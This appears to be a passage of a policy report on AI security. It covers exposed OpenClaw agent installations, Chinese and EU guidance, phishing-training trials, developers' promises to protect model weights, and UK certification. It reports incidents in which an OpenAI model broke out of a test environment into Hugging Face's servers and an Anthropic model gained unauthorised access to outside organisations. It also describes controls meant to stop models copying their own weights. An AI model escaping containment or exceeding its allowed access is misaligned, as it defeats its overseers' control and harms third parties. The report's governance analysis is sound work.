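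Comparing two counts from Censys gives the opposite result. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 open installations on 31 January, before any of the Chinese warnings, and Censys' count had nearly tripled by the end of March. This comparison is not sound either, because the January search looked for control pages whose titles contained the program's two earlier names, while the March search looked for anything Censys classified as OpenClaw. The first count would have missed installations that already showed the new name in January.

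Other counts suggest the problem was worse. Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, wrote in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the company observed more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February. Four days later, Constantinescu (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's figure in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* and noted that it was far above counts published earlier the same day. Claw Times reported that a Cato Networks executive, during an interview at the RSAC security conference in late March, looked up the number on Censys and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week before.

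| When (2026) | Who counted | Open installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys, by the program's earlier names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 |
| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Cato Networks, using Censys | Almost 500,000 |
| Reported 31 March | Qihoo 360 | More than 170,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 |

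The last three figures date from about the same time, and two come from the same company's data, yet the highest is eight times the lowest. It is unlikely that nearly nine in ten open installations disappeared within days, so the two searches probably counted different things. Someone could therefore make a warning look like a success or a failure by choosing which figures to compare from before and after it.

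The dates don't show much about whether the warnings worked. The ministry's warning of 5 February came before SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000, the highest figure for that month. That doesn't prove the warning failed, since OpenClaw was spreading fast and the number might have risen further without the warning. Assessing the two March warnings would require a count from just before 10 March and another from a week or two after, made with the same search. No such pair appears to have been published.

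Even if the number did fall, something other than the warnings could have caused it. A change to a safer default setting is an unlikely cause, at least in OpenClaw itself. Censys found in January that the program already accepted connections only from the same machine by default, and that its instructions advised people who needed remote access to use an encrypted connection. CNCERT's complaint about fragile defaults may have concerned other settings, such as how much of the computer the agent could control.

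The one-click versions differ because their users run the agent on a rented server and have to reach it from elsewhere. If Tencent had changed its template so that new servers were no longer exposed to the internet, the number of exposed installations would have fallen as people replaced old servers, whether or not anyone had read a warning. It is unclear whether Tencent or its competitors did this.

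Fading interest would look the same in a scan, because people who tried OpenClaw for two weeks and stopped paying for the server would disappear from the count just like people who secured OpenClaw. The effect of official warnings is also hard to separate from that of news coverage. In the week of the ministry's first alert, OpenClaw was in the headlines because Moltbook, a new social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed private data on thousands of people.

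The location of the remaining installations is little evidence that the warnings worked. About half of the 63,070 were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, with some 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. CyberDesserts suspects that detailed security advice had not reached many Chinese users, but this is a guess. There is no comparable Chinese figure from February to show whether the number there had fallen faster or more slowly than elsewhere.

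Censys could probably answer part of the question by searching its own records for each day of February and March and separating Chinese servers from the rest. Suppose the count fell by 40% on Chinese servers and 25% elsewhere in the two weeks after 10 March. The 25% would roughly indicate the effect of publicity and fading interest everywhere, so the Chinese warnings could explain at most 15 percentage points of the fall. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because Chinese cloud companies might have changed their templates in the same fortnight. A randomised mailing to owners would be a more reliable test.

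A scan also measures only one of the things the agencies asked for, and cannot show whether users restricted the agent's permissions or stopped installing untrusted extensions. When an owner closes the port (the numbered channel outsiders use to reach a program), the installation drops out of the count, but the agent has as much power over the computer as before.

### Advice for every AI user in China

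On 5 August, after the OpenClaw warnings, China's Ministry of State Security published a broader guide for individuals, which the state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported in *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026). The ministry told people not to type identity-card numbers, bank-card numbers or home addresses into AI applications, and to give an AI tool only the permissions it needs. It also warned against using foreign AI tools of unknown origin and against putting classified material into any online AI tool.

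An incident in July prompted the guide. An OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nothing in the guide would have prevented this; only people at OpenAI and Hugging Face could have done so. A user who withholds a bank-card number from a chatbot only limits what a later breach can expose. Some of the guide's instructions are not about AI security, such as the one to rely on official announcements when AI-generated text concerns government policy.

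TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued its own guideline for individual users on 24 August. It advises them to get AI services through legitimate channels and remember that output may be wrong or biased, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Using legitimate channels is a security measure because a copy of an AI program from an unofficial site may contain harmful code.

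Three weeks later, on 14 September, TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The committee had published the first two versions in 2024 and 2025, and it wrote the third with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework covers many risks besides security, including bias, robots that injure people and the loss of human control over AI.

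TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) assigns responsibilities to users as well as to model developers, service providers and other groups. A chapter of about four pages covers using AI applications safely, and a longer appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The agent risks it lists closely match the OpenClaw case. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, an attacker may redirect it from its task or tamper with the tools it calls, and false information may get into its memory and affect later decisions.

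None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework was guidance, but that regulators could assess companies against it. He also thought that companies which followed it would gain their customers' trust. Companies therefore have some reason to read the framework even without a penalty. An individual running OpenClaw on a home computer has no regulator or customers to satisfy, so the only incentive is the danger itself. There is no sign that TC260 or the ministry has measured whether individuals changed anything after reading the advice.

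### Trials of phishing training

Employers can require staff to take security training as well as publish advice. Researchers have tested this training in controlled trials, where staff are assigned to it at random to avoid a selection effect. These trials concern security in general, and nearly all deal with phishing.

The most thorough trial of staff training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital and clinic system in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned the employees to groups. Employees who fell for a fake email immediately saw a lesson, unless they were in the control group. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email they had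 just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. If 100 out of 1,000 untrained employees would fall for an email, about 83 would still do so after this kind of training, which barely hinders an attacker who needs only one password.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but about 30% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, more than half of the employees failed at least once. Making employees slightly more alert on average does not protect an organisation from an email on a subject they care about.

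The hospital system also required a yearly cybersecurity course. Employees took it at different times of year, so the researchers could compare people who had just finished it with people who had taken it many months before. They found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the course and how likely they were to fail a test.

One reason for the small effect is that few people paid attention to the lessons. In about three-quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the training page, and in a third they closed it at once. Those who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later, but employees chose whether to finish it, so the difference may be a selection effect. People who completed several of the read-only lessons were more likely to fail later, which is equally hard to interpret.

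A second large trial had similar results. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on how many people clicked or how many reported the email. Click rates again varied with the difficulty of the email, from 7% for easy ones to 15% for hard ones.

The best evidence that training works comes from an older study, *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2009), a randomised trial with 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. People who received a short lesson after falling for a fake email were less likely to fall for another one 28 days later, and a second lesson helped further. But the participants had volunteered, so they were probably readier to read the lesson than busy hospital staff who had not asked for it. The trial at UC San Diego Health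 is a better guide to what happens when an employer trains everyone.

Companies that sell training report much larger improvements. KnowBe4, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that the share of employees who fell for its test emails dropped from 33.1% before training to 4.1% after a year. KnowBe4 had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the drop could come from staff learning to recognise the test emails, or from easier emails later in the year. The subject of an email mattered so much at UC San Diego Health that easier emails alone could produce a large apparent improvement.

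Staff can still provide useful warnings. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) studied more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that lessons given after someone clicked on a phishing email did not make people more resistant, but that enough employees reported suspicious emails through a button in their mail program for the company to detect new attacks quickly. Detecting attacks this way takes only a few alert employees, so it does not depend on everyone being careful, as prevention does.

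### Training people to use AI securely

No comparable trial appears to have tested whether training makes people use AI tools more securely. Surveys report only how many people have had such training. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and the company CybSafe surveyed more than 6,500 people in seven countries for their 2025 report *Oh, Behave!*. Of those who used AI tools, 58% said they had received no training on the security or privacy risks. The survey also found that 43% had shared sensitive work information with such tools without their employer's knowledge. Training might reduce that figure, but people may also share confidential information because they are in a hurry, even when they know they shouldn't.

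The phishing results apply to some AI risks better than others. Deciding what to type into a chatbot is like deciding whether to click on a link, since a person has to get it right many times a day while thinking about something else. Training will probably do little there, for the same reasons it did little at UC San Diego Health. Closing an OpenClaw installation to the internet takes one settings change, after which the owner no longer has to be alert. A clear warning that reaches the owner could work better there than a phishing lesson does, although the scans don't prove that it did.

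Alertness hardly helps against prompt injection. A careful employee might notice a strange sender's address, but can't notice an instruction hidden in an email that only the AI assistant reads. Training could persuade employees to give the assistant fewer permissions, but a firm can limit those permissions more reliably by setting them itself.

### How many UK businesses know the campaigns

In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, 30% of UK businesses said they knew of Cyber Aware, the government's campaign for basic online security, when interviewers mentioned it. Only 1% named the NCSC without a prompt. The share that had trained staff in cybersecurity stayed at 19%. All three figures concern security in general.

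The 30% figure is weak evidence that the campaign changed anything. The name "Cyber Aware" sounds familiar even to people who have never seen an advert for it, and those who do remember the campaign may not remember its advice. Even if the firms that know the campaign were more secure than the rest, this could be because firms that already care about security are more likely to notice it.

The unchanged training figure is a little more informative because it concerns something firms say they did. It is not evidence that more employers are acting on the government's message, though the campaign may have encouraged other measures, and the share might have fallen without it. Even a rise would not have proved that security had improved, since the trials at UC San Diego Health and the financial technology company make it doubtful that more training of the usual kind would greatly reduce the number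 of successful attacks.

Cyber Aware has recommended a few specific habits, including turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Email companies know how many of their customers have turned it on. If the government advertised first in randomly chosen towns, those companies could compare uptake there with uptake in the other towns, without asking anyone whether they had heard of the campaign. The separate campaign for Cyber Essentials is easier to track, because the government can count the certificates.

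## Developers' promises to protect model weights: the White House, the EU and California

Only developers and their suppliers can protect model weights, so warning users does not help. In July 2023, the White House persuaded seven AI companies to promise publicly that they would protect their weights, and nine more later made the same promise. Researchers looked for public evidence from before the end of 2024 that the companies had kept this promise, and found some for only five of the sixteen. The companies may have done much more than they disclosed. The EU and California have since backed similar promises with law, but there is no published evidence yet that weights have become harder to steal.

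### What the companies promised

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out their eight commitments, two of which concern security.

In the third commitment, the companies promise to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, such as employees who might steal or leak weights. They agree to give access only to people who need the weights for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls weights "the most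 essential part of an AI system".

The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses. A company can set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws). Weaknesses include unsafe model behaviour, so the commitment covers more than security.

A company could keep these promises without doing much. It decides for itself what "appropriately secure" means, and its insider programme only has to protect the weights as well as the company protects its most valuable trade secrets, even if that protection is poor.

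The scope was also narrow. In the July 2023 text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best. Read literally, the commitments did not commit a company to protecting any weights unless it developed a stronger model.

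The text sets no deadline for either security commitment and no penalty for breaking it. The White House described the promises as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations".

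### Only five companies published evidence on weights

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if the researchers found public documents showing it had done what the indicator described.

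The research team used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people answering yes at random half the time would agree on about 50%, so the scores are far from arbitrary, but many depended on judgement.

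The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero on it and the other five all had gaps.

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access limited to those who need it |
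|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

"No" here means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence.

One passage of the paper gives the average for weight security as 22.9% instead of 17%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it almost certainly comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models (the most capable of their time). The 16 companies have 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three included, and 8 (16.7%) without them.

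The lower figure fits the count of 11 zeros, which includes Palantir. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out altogether, which gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. The overall average rounds to 53% with or without Palantir's three points.

### A zero may mean silence

Some companies clearly missed points because documentation was missing. Nvidia sells relevant security services to its clients, but it got no points because it did not clearly say that it used them for its own models. Amazon missed the point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models. Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights, though it is unlikely that Anthropic let every employee copy the weights.

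The promise also matters less to companies that publish their models' weights, because it protects the weights from theft only until release. Meta publishes the weights of its main models, and Nvidia publishes those of Nemotron, the model the researchers used to score the company.

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so the researchers scored weight security by a standard that the companies had not accepted. Developers can also have good reason to keep security details secret. A thief who knows which software controls access to the weights can look for flaws in it, and one who knows which team has access can target its members with phishing emails.

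Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full transparency about weight security could undermine it. But they argue that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harming themselves. They also think it is fair to judge prominent public promises by public evidence, especially since the companies say they support transparency.

This reply is convincing for general facts. A thief learns almost nothing from being told that a large AI company has a programme to detect insider threats, because any competent thief would already assume it. The reply is less convincing for details, since one company's decision to publish something doesn't prove that publishing it was harmless. The facts that are safest to disclose are also the least useful for judging how good the security is. A company could earn all three points by publishing three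 sentences on its website, without anyone checking whether they were true.

Companies averaged 34% on bounties, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these low scores, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. But the scoring was stricter than the White House text, which lets a company either start a new bounty programme or add AI to an existing one. The researchers gave a separate point for each, so Adobe got half marks for adding its image generator Firefly to its existing programme.

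If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise. The other eight were Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For these eight, the missing evidence is a stronger reason to suspect a broken promise than a score of zero on weight security. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme towards its commitment but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

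### What the promises changed, and how to write better ones

Even a perfect score would not prove that the promise changed anything, because the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or any company that had not signed. When they used an AI search tool to find more documents, they asked for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did before making the promise.

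The differences between signatories look much like a selection effect. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical advice, but the gap could also be a selection effect. Scoring archived documents from June 2023 and companies that never signed would help separate these explanations.

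The paper makes three recommendations to governments that collect such promises:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. "Appropriately secure environment" does neither.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** Protecting weights means little to a company that largely does not develop models, as Palantir's confused score illustrates.
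- **Let the public verify it.** Companies could, for example, report after six months what they had done for each commitment. The researchers particularly want such reports to make clear whether a company changed its behaviour because of the promise.

The first two would improve almost any promise. The third is the hardest to apply to weights, because the evidence that would convince a sceptical expert is often the evidence most useful to a thief. A company could instead show that evidence to a regulator in confidence, which is roughly the approach the EU has chosen.

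### What the EU code protects, and against whom

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it calls "models with systemic risk", to protect them adequately against cyberattack. Companies can choose to show compliance by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirement, which is the main difference from the UK's code of practice and the White House promises.

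CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Signatories promise to protect their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. This protection starts during development and lasts until they publish or securely delete the weights.

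Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The company therefore decides whether to prepare for foreign intelligence services, but it must consider how capable its models are and will become. The developer of one of the world's strongest models could hardly argue that no government would want to steal it.

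An appendix lists the measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months who has access. They run background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights. They also limit how fast data can leave any system that can reach the weights, because a large model's weights are an enormous file that takes a long time to copy over a slow connection.

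The appendix treats the model as a possible insider threat. It requires isolated environments to stop a model from copying its own weights out of them, and checks of the training data for signs of poisoning.

These measures are far more precise than the White House text, but signatories can avoid or delay some of them. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable. It must bring in outside security reviewers only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

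A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief would do better to download the stronger model for free. But an attacker who can alter a model's weights can change how it behaves for everyone who uses it, and that danger remains even when a stronger model is freely available.

The code lets officials examine security details that a company would be unwise to publish. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on its Security Goal, its measures and how they meet the goal. The signatory also justifies any replacement measures and, where confidentiality allows, includes reports from outside security reviews.

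### Who signed, and what they got for it

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies, and the security measures bind only signatories with the most advanced models.

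Seven of the 16 companies that made promises to the White House are on the list of signatories to the EU code of practice, but Meta is not. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign by the time the first names came out.

Signing the code makes dealing with the regulator easier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code and trusts them more. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

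These are better incentives than public praise, because they save a company work whether or not its customers care about security. But the Commission acknowledged that companies might need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place, and said it would at first treat signatories that had not finished as acting in good faith. Signatories may also withdraw at any time. A signature from July 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a company had the measures in place that year.

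### The EU starts asking questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before enforcement began.

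The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also asked providers of the most advanced models about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the main concern was how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. They have to answer the EU's request for details of their security practices, and a company that ignores a second request risks a fine.

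In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems carried out cyberattacks. OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, said the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

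The OpenAI incident is relevant to weight security, although neither incident was a theft of weights. The code relies partly on isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out, and OpenAI's model had got out of an isolated test environment. Although both companies had signed the code, the incidents still happened, and the Commission still asked the companies for more than they had offered.

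It is unclear how far the Commission's powers extend. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The answer could also matter for theft, because a developer's newest and most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not yet put on the market. If the Act does not apply before release, the Commission could find it hard to enforce security when those weights most need it.

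A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such threats may make companies more careful, but they would be of little use after a theft, because a recall cannot retrieve a stolen copy. There is no sign so far that the Commission has fined a company for protecting its weights badly, or published what it learned from the companies' answers.

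### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

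The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest defences can comply. It must describe them honestly and keep to them, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so such a company may worry more about embarrassment or a lawsuit from investors than about the fine.

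SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they need to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves readers with much the same problem Wang and colleagues had, because the general statements remain while the details that would show whether the security is any good may be missing.

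The duty to report incidents to the state is also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign government stole a developer's weights, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt.

| | White House promises | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 16 companies that signed | Signatories with the most advanced models; the AI Act's duty also covers those that didn't sign | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds |
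| What they do about weights | Limit access, watch for insiders, store weights securely | Choose which attackers to stop and take the listed measures or equivalents | Publish their practices and follow them |
| Who sees the evidence | Anyone, if the company publishes it | The AI Office | Anyone, apart from what the company blacks out |
| Penalty | None in the text | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

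### No sign yet of a follow-up

No assessment from 2026 appears to repeat the scoring by Wang and colleagues or to report independent checks of how well the leading developers protect their weights. Repeating the scoring would be worthwhile, but the result would be easy to misread. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe their security, so the average of 17% would probably rise even if no company had changed its security. Researchers would need to compare the frameworks with older documents and separate newly adopted practices from those that companies already had but had not disclosed.

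Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, come closest to a recent assessment. They think developers have only partly put the best-known advice on protecting weights into practice, and that the security of the infrastructure used to build and run advanced AI remains "significantly underdeveloped". This is the judgement of two policy researchers, not a measurement of particular companies, so it cannot show whether security improved or worsened after the promises.

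Incidents don't show whether the promises improved security either. In October 2026, attackers reached unfinished weights at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that had signed neither the White House promises nor the EU code. No similar theft from a signatory has become public, but a theft can go unnoticed or unreported.

### Voluntary levels or compulsory checks

The best-known advice is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND. It defines five security levels, each based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

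| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Levels like these would remove much of the vagueness in the White House text. If a developer promised to reach level 3 by a certain date, an assessor would know what to test, which the phrase "appropriately secure" leaves unclear. The minimum Security Goal in the EU code corresponds roughly to level 3, and the code cites the RAND report as a source that signatories can compare their measures against.

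There is a good case for keeping the levels voluntary for now. When RAND published its report, it thought nobody could yet reach level 5, and it makes little sense to legally require security that engineers don't know how to build. Security methods are also changing fast, so a fixed list in law could force developers to spend money on outdated measures.

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance. They focus on tampering with models, for which they say there is no equivalent of RAND's levels, but better access controls and insider programmes would also help against theft. They don't expect guidance to be enough, because they think market incentives alone are unlikely to get the necessary research and engineering funded. They therefore also want the government to fund research and help developers share information about threats.

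They also recommend that teams from the US intelligence agencies test developers' security by trying to break into their systems. These teams know how foreign agencies work and can keep the results secret. Such a test would give far better evidence of a developer's security than a published policy. If the tests are optional, however, the companies with the most weaknesses to hide can decline to take part.

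The basic argument for compulsory checks is that developers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the damage.

Strict security also slows research, because staff need permission for things they used to do freely. A developer that voluntarily aims for level 4 may fall behind one that stops at level 2. A shared legal requirement removes that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

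Security levels also don't solve the problem of trust if each developer awards its own, because outsiders would be unable to tell an accurate claim of level 3 from an exaggerated one. This would be self-attestation, which US defence purchasing has also relied on.

Compulsory checks also have drawbacks. An AI Office with a few dozen evaluators can't inspect many companies thoroughly, and it would have to compete with developers for experts. The reports it collects also describe the defences of several leading developers, which makes the office worth attacking. Inspectors would reduce this risk if they examined the most sensitive details on the developer's premises and took away only their conclusions.

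Compulsory checks seem better for the few developers whose models would be most dangerous if stolen, with voluntary security levels for everyone else. The checks could require a minimum level that is achievable today and rises as methods improve. They would also ease the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that publishes a low level shows thieves where to try first, so companies with weak security have a reason to say nothing. If every leading developer has to pass the same test before it can sell its model, the regulator can announce that a company passed without revealing which one is weakest.

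## Certification: Cyber Essentials in the UK and the Cyber Trust mark in Singapore

The UK has offered organisations a certificate for basic computer security, Cyber Essentials, since 2014. Ministers say it is proven to work because certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims. But nobody appears to have published the calculation, and careful organisations may be more likely to apply, which could explain some of the difference. The scheme also covers security in general rather than AI in particular. Singapore added AI security to two similar certificates in April 2025 but has published no results so far.

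### Five measures and two levels

Cyber Essentials grew out of investigations by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, into attacks on several large organisations. According to NCSC's 2025 brochure *Cyber Essentials*, the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five measures would have stopped them. Computer Weekly lists the measures as a firewall between the organisation's network and the internet, settings that leave attackers few ways in, prompt security updates, limits on who can use which data and services, and protection against malware.

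These measures should stop an attacker who uses publicly known tools over the internet. They would also help with some AI risks, since a firewall can keep strangers away from an open Ollama server, but they don't protect against poisoned training data.

At the basic level, an organisation answers questions about its own systems and an assessor checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the systems. Both certificates last 12 months. According to the NCSC, 1.1% of applicants fail the basic level. The rate may be low because applicants fix their problems before they apply, perhaps with the scheme's free online readiness tool, but it may also be low because it is easy to give the right answers on a form.

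UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million get free cyber insurance if they certify their whole organisation under Cyber Essentials. The cover is limited to £25,000, according to *Insurance Cover* by CyberSmart, a company that sells certification. *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, says that policyholders must keep installing updates for critical software and that organisations that already have a policy can opt out.

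Some government contracts provide a stronger incentive. Soon after the launch, the government began to require the certificate from suppliers that handle sensitive or personal information under certain contracts, so firms that want those contracts must get certified even if they don't care about security.

### What certified organisations told the evaluators

In 2023, DSIT commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to find out whether the scheme had made organisations more secure. The resulting *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) draws on a survey of 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate, interviews with 33 of them, and a comparison survey of 516 organisations that had never been certified.

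| What organisations with a current or lapsed certificate said | Share |
|---|---|
| The scheme made them more confident of being protected | 91% |
| The scheme improved their understanding of the risks | 85% |
| They were confident that the five measures protect against common threats | 82% |
| They had taken further security steps beyond the five measures | 76% |
| The scheme made them take security more seriously | 71% |

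Organisations that had never held a certificate reported similarly high understanding and confidence, which the evaluation attributes to overconfidence. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of what the scheme achieved.

Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five measures without the scheme. If they were right, certification changed little about their security practices. But some interviewees said certification had exposed weaknesses they had not known about, so organisations may have underestimated how much work it prompted.

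The evaluation gives better evidence that the certificate helps buyers. Of the organisations with a current or lapsed certificate, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23% of those that had never held one. Some 15% required certificates from their own suppliers. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that a government contract required it (35%).

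Of the certified organisations surveyed, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, while 57% found it too difficult to judge.

The evidence for the measures themselves is stronger. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five measures mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit over the internet. None were mitigated without the measures. This is a reason to adopt them, but a certificate adds protection only if it leads an organisation to do something it would not otherwise have done.

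### Where the 92% comes from

An earlier insurance figure was 80%. The evaluation traces it to the NCSC's annual review for 2023, which compared 2022 claims by certified organisations with claims by others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

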